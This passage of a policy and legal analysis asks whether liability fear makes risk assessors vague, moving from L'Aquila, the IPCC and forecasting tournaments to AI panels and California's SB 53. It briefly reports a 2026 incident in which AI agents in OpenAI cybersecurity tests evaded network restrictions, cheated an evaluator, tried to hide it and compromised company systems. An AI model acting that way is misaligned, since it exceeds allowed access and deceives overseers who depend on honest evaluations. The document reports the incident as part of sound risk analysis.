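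A false alarm in 1992 shows what Shanklin had in mind. That February, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic in the spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the scientists of spreading panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Nobody had sued or prosecuted anyone, but ridicule was enough to make the agency promise to wait until it was certain.

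Liability for missed events would push assessors the other way. Under the threshold formula, a large M makes them warn too readily, whereas we would expect least drama when F is larger than M. Climate scientists may be mocked within months for exaggerating, but may die before anyone notices that they underestimated sea level rise. If courts punished climate assessors for missed dangers, their reports might become more alarming and perhaps also closer to what the assessors believe.

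The least-drama argument has weaknesses, some of which Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. It rests on a few quantities. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and the temperature projections in the next three were broadly right. Underestimates can also result from missing physics rather than timidity. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg objected to a popular version of the thesis, saying that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The evidence for a cautious bias is stronger for ice and sea level than for climate science in general.

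Brysse and colleagues think the habit comes mainly from scientific culture, which values restraint. They point to the dispute in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. No industry or government cared about the answer, but some geologists still resisted the idea, partly because it was so dramatic.

The same cautious panel nevertheless attaches numbers to its words: in IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. So a large group of scientists who have to reach consensus can publish probabilities, and the IPCC does so routinely. The ranges are coarse for rare disasters, since "very unlikely" covers 9%, 2% and 0.1%. They also did not help with the long-term future of the Antarctic ice, on which the 2007 report stated that there was "no consensus".

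Readers do not always take probability words as the panel intends. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues found that people understood the scales used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence bodies less well than scales based on evidence of how readers interpret such words.

### Why clinicians avoid percentages

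Psychiatrists and psychologists often have to judge whether a patient or prisoner will become violent. If a patient whom an American clinician judged safe hurts someone, the victim may sue. Clinicians are still a useful case here because researchers have asked them why they avoid numbers. In a survey of 55 practising clinicians, only one used numerical probabilities to communicate risk, and the group gave nine reasons for not doing so.

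Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that a leading reason clinicians left out specific figures was that they did not believe research supported them. If they are right about the research, leaving the number out is an honest response to weak evidence. The same page reports that lay people have trouble interpreting percentages and similar formats.

Experts can misread numerical estimates too. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than when they read that violence was "20% likely". *Communicating Violence Risk* suggests that this happens because people picture twenty violent patients more easily than a percentage. An assessor who knows this has a sincere reason to worry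 about how readers will use a number, but also a reason to choose the format carefully.

Some clinicians leave out the probability because they think other information is more useful. In *Expert Approaches to Communicating Violence Risk*, Heilbrun asked 71 experts to rate six ways of reporting the risk in eight invented cases. They most valued naming the factors that made the person dangerous and saying what would reduce the danger. In the earthquake example, that would mean telling people which houses are weak and where else to sleep, which is specific and useful even without a probability.

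Assessors who give respectable reasons for hedging may have other reasons too. Radiologists who said that fear of lawsuits had changed their recommendations showed no sign of it in their records. A clinician could just as easily make the opposite mistake, sincerely blaming weak research for a vague assessment that fear of cross-examination also influenced.

Clinicians' behaviour could help to separate their motives for hedging. A clinician who thinks the evidence is too weak would probably give even a trusted colleague no number, or only a very wide range. One who worries about being misunderstood would probably give the number to a statistician but not to a jury. One who fears being sued would probably mention the number in conversation but leave it out of the file.

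This test assumes that the clinician has a number in mind, but *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* casts doubt on that. People's estimates of the probability that a psychiatric patient would harm someone depended strongly on the response scale they were given, and so did forensic clinicians' estimates. If beliefs change with the scale, some of the apparent gap between private belief and published wording comes from the questionnaire.

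### Judged on results or on method

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that knowing they will have to justify their judgments can make people less biased, more biased or neither, depending on who is judging and on what grounds. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which this pressure made probability estimates better calibrated, and others in which it made people defensive or put them off any option with uncertain odds.

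Tetlock told Beck (2017) that people who are held accountable sometimes conform to the views of those they answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer for their judgments sometimes stressed what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Claudio Eva's tactful silence about the energy theory at L'Aquila looks like the same behaviour.

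Outcome accountability means answering for results, and process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case against each. People judged on results may stay close to the consensus forecast, because their superiors cannot dismiss everybody. They may also over-warn, even with no threat of a lawsuit, by overstating the probability of whatever would be more dangerous to miss and later defending the error as the right mistake to have made. People judged on method may make their work look more rigorous than it is. American intelligence standards issued in 2007 mostly concerned method, and one of them required analysts to caveat their judgments properly. The rule is sensible, but an anxious analyst can easily satisfy it by adding caveats that the evidence does not call for.

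In a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, researchers randomly assigned about 1,850 volunteers to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally. The volunteers forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from ratings of the volunteers' written reasoning.

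The forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best. Their averaged forecasts had a Brier score (on a 0 to 2 scale) of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the method group. The differences between individuals were smaller. The accuracy group's lead over the method group grew as the season went on, probably because its members were freer to learn from their mistakes. The method group wrote more persuasive explanations, which led readers to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the accuracy group.

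This need not contradict the earlier argument that assessors will publish numbers more readily if courts judge their method, because the tournament scored every forecast, including those about events that never happened, while a criminal court considers only the week in which the earthquake struck. The tournament also required everyone to give a number, so it provides no evidence on whether either kind of accountability makes people vague.

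### Measuring liability's share

No study has measured vagueness on the same scale among assessors who can be sued and similar assessors who cannot, so nobody knows what percentage of hedging is due to liability. Very vague wording can arise without liability, as it did on Kent's board. Liability could explain at most the extra vagueness among assessors who can be sued. If 40% of risk statements were vague among assessors who could not be sued and 50% among those who could, liability would explain at most 10 of the 50 percentage points, or a fifth of the vague statements in the second group.

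Fear of liability probably explains a small share of the vagueness in prose written by committees, because weak evidence, disagreement and fear of ridicule already make them vague. It may explain a considerably larger share of assessors' silence, as when the credit rating agencies withdrew their ratings only from the documents that carried the new liability.

An experiment could give a better answer. Professional assessors would first record their private probabilities anonymously, in at least two formats, to show whether they hold a stable number. Researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups. They would tell the first group that nobody could sue over their public statements, the second that a court would judge them by the outcome, and the third that a court would judge their method. All would expect the same press coverage. Each assessor would then write a public statement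 or decline to. Readers who did not know the legal rule would say what probability each statement conveyed. Over-warning would raise the readers' average above the writer's private figure, and vagueness would spread out their answers.

The researchers would need nearly 390 statements under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vague statements from 40% to 50%. If the 407 officials in the experiments of Friedman and colleagues were split into two groups and gave one statement each, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more. An imaginary lawsuit is also less frightening than a real one, so a null result would not rule out an effect from real liability.

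Italy's new shield from criminal liability may allow a comparison, because it seems to cover only some members of the Major Risks Commission. If each member wrote down a private probability and a proposed public statement before the group discussed them, researchers could check whether the protected members' statements matched their probabilities more closely. Because the commission is small, researchers would need to collect these notes over many meetings. They would also need to keep the notes confidential, since a prosecutor might seek them.

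## What AI panels publish and how exposed they are

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned of severe risks twice in 2026 and gave no probability either time. Its members are very probably immune from lawsuits and prosecution over what they write for it, so legal exposure is a poor explanation for the missing probabilities. The scientists who write the International AI Safety Report lack that immunity, but few people would have grounds to sue them. AI companies are more exposed, because California can fine the largest of them for misleading statements about the same risks.

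### How the UN panel words catastrophe

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report in July. In its summary, the panel (2026) wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report contains no probability for such outcomes and no confidence scale like the one in the IPCC's climate reports.

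By the strict definition, the sentence is vague, because neither a century without a catastrophe nor a catastrophe next year would count against it. The panel also wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. That gives a direction but no starting point, so it fits a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% as well as one from 5% to 50%.

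The panel was firmer about the present. It wrote that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that agents will obey them, a claim that a single valid guarantee would refute.

In September the panel published a brief about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that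 the systems will stay controllable.

The panel left out one quantity but said so, so readers at least know that the number is missing. The addition also guards against a misunderstanding that mattered in L'Aquila, where Judge Billi found that a hedged sentence had reassured people. A scientist with too little data or a lawyer with a nervous client could have written it, so readers can't infer the motive from the wording alone.

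| Document | Wording on severe risk | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel, July 2026 | A gap in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Nothing |
| UN panel, July 2026 | The risk of losing control "grows significantly" with more autonomy | A steady or falling risk, if anyone could measure it |
| UN panel, July 2026 | No scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions | A valid guarantee |
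| UN panel, September 2026 | No estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control | Nothing, because it makes no forecast |

The panel does not sound timid. Its September press release describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". When the July report came out, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, went further than the report and called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high", according to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026). She gave no number either, but someone worried about being sued would have had good reason to keep to the agreed wording.

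### The forecast the panel did publish

The panel was willing to print uncertain forecasts on another subject. Its July report includes the results of a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast for the United States was that AI would contribute roughly 1.2% a year to total factor productivity by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. (Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.)

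The panel acknowledged that the evidence behind this forecast was weak. It noted that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten, and it listed productivity first among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The report still included a number, despite the weak evidence and the disagreement among experts.

Several reasons unrelated to lawsuits could explain why catastrophe got different treatment. One is that a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened may never be scored, whereas the productivity forecast will be, because governments publish productivity statistics every year.

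The panel's mandate also makes it difficult to give an overall probability of "AI catastrophe". The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and excludes military uses of AI. The panel concluded that it also had to leave out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. An overall probability would therefore omit some of the ways a catastrophe might happen. The members could still report a probability for a narrower event, such as a loss of control over a civilian AI system that kills more than a certain number of people.

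They also had little time to agree on one. They wrote the report within about three months of their first meeting, in one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. They describe it as a broad consensus, but people with very different estimates can sign a text that says "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", just as they could with the "serious possibility" of Sherman Kent's board.

The panel also depends on governments. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue its terms of reference, and its donors include Germany, Japan and Spain. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have some reason to avoid publishing a figure that would anger governments, although there is no evidence that this influenced the text.

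Lawyers and officials who edit a draft can also make it vague, but they have less opportunity to do so on this panel than in a government agency. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve its findings. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on matters of substance.

### What the other two panels write

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and is also the UN panel's other co-chair. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that some experts thought risks such as losing control of AI were decades away, while others thought AI could severely endanger public safety within a few years. Readers learn more from these two time frames than from "may", but they can't tell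 whether the second group made up 5% of the experts or 95%.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Its summary is still vague in places. It says AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possible outcome. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the edition says experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

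Bengio and colleagues write that governments started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. An official who learns only that opinions on the likelihood vary widely has to choose which expert to believe.

A hedge can still be useful. The 2026 edition reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Billi dismissed similar wording at L'Aquila as filler, but here the companies acted on it. The phrase does not give the size of the risk, though a decision-maker who has already decided what to do about a danger that nobody can exclude may not need that estimate.

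The European Union's AI Act created a third body, a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the European Commission's AI Office. Its most powerful tool is a "qualified alert", which it uses to warn the Office that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU. The Act requires the experts to describe the facts and give their reasons, but not to estimate a probability. They send the alert to the Office, not the public, much as Italy's geophysics institute sends its earthquake forecasts to the Major Risks Commission.

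### Why UN panel members are probably immune

The resolution that set up the UN panel says that its members serve "in their personal capacity" and does not mention immunity. In UN law, that phrase suggests that members are not personally liable for the panel's work, though a quick reader might conclude that they are.

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946, protects UN officials and, under Section 22, "experts on missions", meaning outsiders given a task by the UN. Countries that have joined the convention may not arrest or detain these experts during their missions. The experts also have immunity from "legal process of every kind" for anything they say, write or do in the course of the mission, and they keep it after the mission ends. This immunity covers criminal charges as well as lawsuits, so it goes much further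 than the indemnity British advisers have.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has explained in two advisory opinions who qualifies as an expert on mission. The first, in 1989, concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN human rights body had asked to write a report on young people. Romania would not let him travel to present it, and argued that Section 22 did not protect him in his own country. The court unanimously disagreed. It held that protection depends on the expert's task, not on a contract, salary or travel, and that it applies against the expert's own government unless that government has made a valid reservation to the convention. The court also noted that the UN had long treated committee members as experts on missions when they served in a personal capacity rather than as state representatives.

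That description closely fits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it within the United Nations, appointed its members and gave them a task. The panel states at the end of its July report that its members have been designated "United Nations experts on mission". These facts strongly suggest that Section 22 protects the panel's reports, but neither the report nor the resolution mentions immunity, and no court has ruled on this panel.

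The second opinion, in 1999, involved something closer to a risk statement. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. He told a magazine that he was looking into complaints that business figures were manipulating Malaysia's courts. Companies then sued him for defamation in four cases, demanding about $112 million in total. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken as part of his mission, but the Malaysian courts did not treat the certification as conclusive.

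The International Court of Justice held, by 14 votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It said that national courts must decide on immunity at the start of a case and may set aside the Secretary-General's view only for the most compelling reasons. Interviews can therefore be protected as well as reports. Ressa's remarks at the launch of the July report would probably be protected, but a podcast in which a member promoted their own company probably would not.

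The immunity can also be waived. It belongs to the UN, not the expert, and Section 23 gives the Secretary-General the right and the duty to waive it if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests. A member who took money to falsify a finding might well lose it. A waiver would be hard to justify for an honest forecast that turned out badly, because experts who expected to lose their immunity that way could hardly be independent.

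Immunity does not always prevent lawsuits or government interference. Cumaraswamy spent more than two years in litigation before the court gave its opinion, and Mazilu's government kept him at home for much of his mission. A panel member who has read about these cases might still be afraid.

### The same scientists without the treaty

The British Crown owns the text of the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The UN only nominated a representative to the advisory panel. The writers do not work on the report for the UN, so they depend on the ordinary law of whichever country they are sued in. It is unclear whether the British government's indemnity for its advisers would cover a writer in Montreal or Paris who worked on a text the government did not control.

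Three people have worked under both arrangements. Bengio leads both projects, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel. If Bengio put the same probability in both documents, he would probably have legal immunity for only one of them.

If legal exposure were keeping numbers out of the reports, the UN panel should be the more explicit of the two. Yet its July report gave no probability of catastrophe, and its warning about catastrophic outcomes claims little more than the statement by Bengio and colleagues that some uncertain risks "could be severe if they materialise". This comparison is very rough, because the UN panel had less time and answers to the General Assembly. Its members may also not know how well the convention protects them, and how cautiously people write depends on the risk they believe they face.

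### Who could sue, and for what

Even without immunity, most people who might want to sue an AI panel would struggle to bring a case.

| Who might act | On what ground | Main obstacle, leaving immunity aside |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed in an AI disaster | Negligence, for playing down the risk | No close relationship with the panel, and little proof that its words changed what they did |
| Investors who lost money after a report | Negligent misstatement | The panel did not write it to guide their investments |
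| An AI company named in a report | Defamation | The statement may be true, or an honest opinion |
| Prosecutors | Negligent homicide | They must link particular words to particular deaths |
| A member's own government or employer | Dismissal, a travel ban or loss of funding | Depends on the country and the job |

Courts are reluctant to hold that a speaker owes a duty of care to the whole world. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a British company bought shares in another firm after that firm's auditors had approved accounts that overstated its profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, even though the accounts were public and investors could be expected to read them. The audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the firm, not to guide anyone's purchases. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason for this reluctance in 1931, when he warned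 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The UN panel writes for every government and, in practice, for anyone with an internet connection, so its readers are a highly indeterminate class. A court would more easily find a duty of care if a member privately advised a hospital on whether to install a particular AI system, knowing that the hospital would rely on the advice.

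If the panel had written "a 2% chance by 2035" instead of "may", claimants would find it just as hard to show that it owed them a duty of care. If they did show this, the number could make carelessness easier to prove, because an expert witness can check a calculation more easily than a word like "may". But the panel would also have a record of how it arrived at the number, which could help its defence.

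Causation is harder to prove against an AI panel than it was at L'Aquila, because people have no protective habit, like going outside after a tremor, that would guard them against a loss of control over AI. Different wording from the panel might have persuaded governments to regulate, but a claimant would have to show what the legislature would have done, how companies would have responded, and that this would have prevented the disaster.

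Defamation is the more realistic threat, because a claim does not require a disaster. The September press release names OpenAI and Hugging Face, and gives the default interpretation of the incident as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A company could sue over that sentence, as the Malaysian companies did over Cumaraswamy's interview, but it would probably lose, since both companies had disclosed details of the incident and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had investigated it.

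So the panel published a sentence on cybersecurity that carried some legal risk and left out a probability that carried almost none. Fear of a lawsuit cannot explain the omission if the members felt protected by their immunity, and if they did not, they should have worried about the cybersecurity sentence first. A member who had heard about the scientists who went on trial over an earthquake could still have feared the probability more, but someone who knew the law would not have.

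Panel members may have more to fear from their own governments than from any lawsuit. They come from 37 countries, and some of those countries' governments punish unwelcome opinions. Mazilu's case shows that a government can obstruct an expert without suing or charging him. Romania's conduct was unlawful under Section 22, but he still missed the meeting. This kind of pressure could lead to very vague statements about a government's own AI programme, though it is less likely to affect a worldwide probability given without blaming any country.

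The EU's experts face a narrower risk. A qualified alert concerns one company's model, so that company has a reason to object, but it would probably challenge the Commission's resulting decision rather than the experts. The EU treaties also make the Union liable for damage its servants cause in the course of their duties, though it is uncertain whether outside experts count as servants.

### What the disclaimers do

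Both big reports open with a disclaimer. According to the UN panel's disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government or organisation to which a member belongs, and members are not each expected to endorse every point. Much of the rest is diplomatic, such as the statements that place names and maps imply no opinion about borders and that information about companies implies no official endorsement.

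These statements would help an individual member a little, because a claimant who wanted to blame one scientist for one sentence would first have to show that the scientist agreed with it. But the disclaimer does not exclude liability or warn readers against relying on the findings. Such a warning would be odd in a document meant to inform governments' decisions.

Disclaimers written for legal protection look different. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank vouched for a customer's finances "without responsibility". An advertising agency relied on the reference and lost money when the customer failed. The House of Lords said that careless statements can create liability, but that the bank's disclaimer meant it had not accepted any. Lawyers worried about negligence would probably have included similar wording in the UN panel's disclaimer.

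The International AI Safety Report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers, advisers or supporting governments. The next sentence gives the chair, Bengio, "ultimate responsibility" for it. He is therefore answerable for a document that may not express his views. This protects the other contributors better than it protects him, so a chair who feared lawsuits would be very unlikely to choose it.

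These statements of broad consensus also have a drawback besides legal risk. If no member has to endorse any particular point, readers cannot tell whether all 40 members accepted the sentence about catastrophic outcomes or a few objected. A table of the members' anonymous estimates would show this without requiring them to agree.

### What panel members say about their restraint

There appears to be no reported lawsuit against a member of these panels over a risk statement, and none of the members quoted on the subject has cited fear of one. At an event in New York on 21 September, the news agency AFP asked panel members about recent statements by people who had left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had said developers believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports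 the members' answers.

Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing much. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that shouting invites others to shout back.

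These reasons resemble the ones climate scientists give for avoiding drama, which concern credibility, polarisation and the limits of the evidence. Barral's employer also has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, another possible influence unrelated to liability. The resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts, but disclosure does not remove them.

The evidence is limited because the members have served for less than a year, people seldom tell a reporter that they are afraid of being sued, and members may misjudge their own motives, as the radiologists did. Still, seismologists in Italy talked openly about their fear, so if it were common among AI panel members, someone would probably have mentioned it by now.

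### What companies may not say

AI developers make risk statements too, and California regulates those statements directly. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

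The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company could state an explicit probability by adding a time period and a percentage to this definition. The UN panel has no comparable definition of "catastrophic outcomes".

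Suppose a company's own researchers put the chance of such an incident at 3% over the next year. If the company publishes the 3% and explains the method, the good-faith exception should protect it even if the incident happens, provided the estimate was reasonable. If it calls the risk negligible, that statement will contradict its internal files. Protection depends on the method and honesty of a statement rather than the outcome. In the earlier cost model, this made publishing the number the lowest-cost choice.

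The company could also write that it takes catastrophic risk seriously and continues to monitor it. Leaving out the 3% might mislead readers, but that would be much harder to prove than a false claim of safety. On its own, the rule therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. SB 53 limits this by also requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summary does not have to include a number.

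California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation. The UN panel's July report puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion, so the maximum penalty for one misleading statement equals about 11 minutes of its revenue. An investigation might hurt the company more than the fine, because the state could compare what the company told the public with what its own researchers believed.

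## Whether to withhold probabilities or protect those who publish them

People who think fear of liability distorts risk assessments could conclude either that AI panels should leave explicit probabilities of catastrophe out of their reports or that the panels should get a legal shield for publishing them. Both conclusions depend on the panels being legally exposed, and the UN panel mostly isn't. A national panel without immunity might benefit from a narrow shield, but it could get much of the same protection by changing how it collects and publishes its estimates.

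The argument against publishing has four premises:

1. Legal exposure distorts what assessors write.
2. AI panels are legally exposed.
3. A number exposes them more than words do.
4. A distorted number is worse than no number.

The argument for a shield has the same first two premises, along with two others: that a shield would remove the distortion, and that its benefits would outweigh its harms.

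### What both arguments assume

Liability changes what some assessors publish. American rating agencies gave lower ratings after Congress made them easier to sue, and they refused to let companies print their ratings in the documents that carried the new liability. This counts against having panels withhold probabilities, because withholding is one of the distortions that liability causes. A rule against publishing would impose that distortion on every panel member, including those who aren't afraid of being sued.

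Supporters of a rule against publishing probabilities can reply that an open policy of giving no numbers misleads nobody. If members who fear liability quietly adjust a figure, readers will take it for their honest opinion. The reply is fair, but it works only if the panel explains why it left the number out.

The claim that AI panels are exposed to lawsuits is much weaker. The UN panel's members very probably have immunity, and few people would have grounds to sue the writers of the International AI Safety Report. Fear can change wording even when the real risk is tiny, but the obvious remedy is to correct the mistaken fear with a short legal note to each member. That would take far less effort than passing a new law, and governments would still get the estimate.

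A national panel could be more exposed to liability. If a country with criminal negligence laws like Italy's appointed 12 scientists to assess the AI systems in its hospitals, the people at risk would be easy to identify, and local prosecutors would have jurisdiction over all 12 members. British courts are also more willing to find a duty of care when the adviser has a closer connection to the person harmed, according to the Government Office for Science. The other premises matter mainly for panels like this one.

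### Does a number expose a panel more than a word?

A lawyer can put "0.5%" in the first line of a complaint, and people in court will remember it. The panel cannot claim afterwards that it meant something larger, as it could with "unlikely". Journalists will probably have dropped the range and the time period before the case begins. These disadvantages explain why a cautious lawyer would prefer words to numbers.

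But a claimant must prove that the panel was negligent, not just wrong. British law requires an adviser to use reasonable care and skill, and an adviser can meet that standard by following a respected body of professional opinion, provided that opinion is logically defensible. Expert opinion on AI varies widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The paper's own survey of 272 experts put the chance of a much broader catastrophe, from dangerous AI capabilities alone, at 21.5% within five years. The two figures describe different events, but with opinion this varied, a claimant would struggle to show that no competent expert could have said 1%, or 10%.

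Suppose the national panel publishes an estimate of a 0.5% chance of a major AI disaster within ten years, and the disaster happens in the fourth year. Whether the panel should be protected from liability depends largely on why its estimate was so low.

If panel members followed a sound method, they can use their records to defend themselves, since one disaster does not refute a forecast that gave it a 0.5% chance. British weather forecasters failed to predict the great storm of 1987, and the Government Office for Science notes that this did not lead to catastrophic legal liability. A correct forecast would not have stopped the storm from blowing down trees.

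A number exposes a panel more than a word does when someone makes a careless mistake. If the members' estimates came to 5% and the report said 0.5% because someone misplaced a decimal point, anyone could prove the mistake by comparing the report with the worksheet. If the report said only "unlikely", the same carelessness might never be found. But the public benefits when such mistakes can be found, especially if a reader finds them in the week of publication rather than after a disaster.

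If the members believed the probability was 5% but agreed to publish 0.5% to avoid alarm, their emails could badly damage their defense in court. The emails would do nearly as much damage if the report had called the risk "low" instead of giving a number, so the legal danger comes more from the dishonesty than from publishing a probability.

Withholding probabilities can also expose a panel to liability. At L'Aquila, Judge Billi faulted the experts for giving no basis for even a rough probability. In a passage quoted by the Government Office for Science, he also wrote that they had underestimated many risk indicators and "the correlations between those indicators". A panel that publishes its calculation can point to the indicators it considered and how it combined them, instead of having to reconstruct the reasoning behind a "may" under cross-examination after people have died. The appeal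 court did not uphold Billi's view, though, so a lawyer could still recommend vagueness.

The conviction that survived was for false reassurance, and a low probability can also reassure people. The panel can reduce this danger by stating the potential harm along with the probability. A 0.5% chance of an event that would kill a million people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, which few readers would find reassuring.

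An estimate that damages a company raises different legal questions. Suppose the panel publishes a 3% chance that a named company's newest model will contribute to a serious incident within a year. If the company is worth $50 billion and its share price falls by a tenth, investors lose $5 billion. British lawyers call this pure economic loss because it involves no injury or property damage. Courts rarely award compensation for it unless the two sides had a special relationship. After an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, claimants sued an animal health institute and the government department that regulated it. Their case failed at an early stage, essentially for this reason.

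The owners of a guesthouse did win a case over official advice, after a council officer negligently threatened to close them down unless they carried out building works, 90% of which turned out to be unnecessary. But the officer had dealt with the owners directly and told them what to do, and a panel writing for the whole world does neither.

The company could also sue for defamation, but it might object more to being called "reckless" than to a probability of "3%". Publishing the method makes an honest opinion easier to defend because readers can see its basis. Most of the legal risk comes from naming the company, which a worldwide probability of catastrophe doesn't do.

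Publishing numbers also carries the risk that later numbers will contradict them. If the panel publishes 0.5% in 2027 and 4% in 2028, a claimant will ask what was wrong with the first estimate, much as Billi used Enzo Boschi's old forecast against him. If the panel wrote "may" in both reports, nobody would notice the change. The panel can limit this risk by explaining each revision at the time.

The premise is therefore true of a panel that makes a checkable mistake, and partly true of one that revises its estimates. If a panel has worked carefully and kept records, a numerical probability may well be safer than a verbal one, at least where courts judge the panel's method.

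### If the number is distorted

Whether a distorted number is worse than none depends on the size of the distortion and on the decision. A safeguard that costs $500 million and would prevent a $100 billion disaster is worth buying if the chance of the disaster over the period is above 0.5%. A distorted number does harm when it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. If the panel believes the chance is 2% but over-warns and publishes 6%, the government rightly buys the safeguard. If the panel believes 0.1% and publishes 1%, the government spends $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

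Without a number, officials have to guess what probability a phrase means, and Sherman Kent's colleagues showed how widely such guesses can differ. A figure that is wrong by a factor of two or three will often serve officials better than guessing, but one that is wrong by a factor of ten may serve them worse, because its precision discourages them from looking further.

The best evidence for withholding probabilities comes from the bond market. Once investors suspected that some downgrades were defensive, they seem to have given less weight to the honest ones too, though they did not ignore them completely.

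Some people object to probabilities of AI catastrophe because they think the evidence behind them is too weak. That objection would be just as strong if nobody could sue a panel, so it needs a separate answer.

### What a shield would gain and cost

Legal immunity can remove only the vagueness that comes from fear of liability. The UN panel is the most relevant test, and the result is discouraging. Its members have about the strongest immunity an adviser can get, yet they published no probability of catastrophe. Supporters of immunity can answer that the members have served for less than a year and may not know how well the law protects them. Still, if a national parliament passed a similar immunity, its advisers would not necessarily publish probabilities.

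First, legal protection might make scientists less careful. A second round of estimates takes them several weeks they can hardly spare, and one reason to do it is that they might have to justify skipping it in court. But scientists also care about their reputations, and military doctors whose patients could not sue them did no measurable harm. The loss of care is probably small for panels that publish their work, but larger for those that don't.

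The second is less redress. After an AI disaster, injured people would mostly sue the company that built or ran the system, because it would have more money and a closer connection to the harm. Immunity for the panel would therefore do little to limit their redress. It would do more to limit the redress of a company that the panel wrongly blamed for an incident, which might have no remedy except to ask for a correction. A panel with immunity should therefore promise to publish corrections, along with the company's reply.

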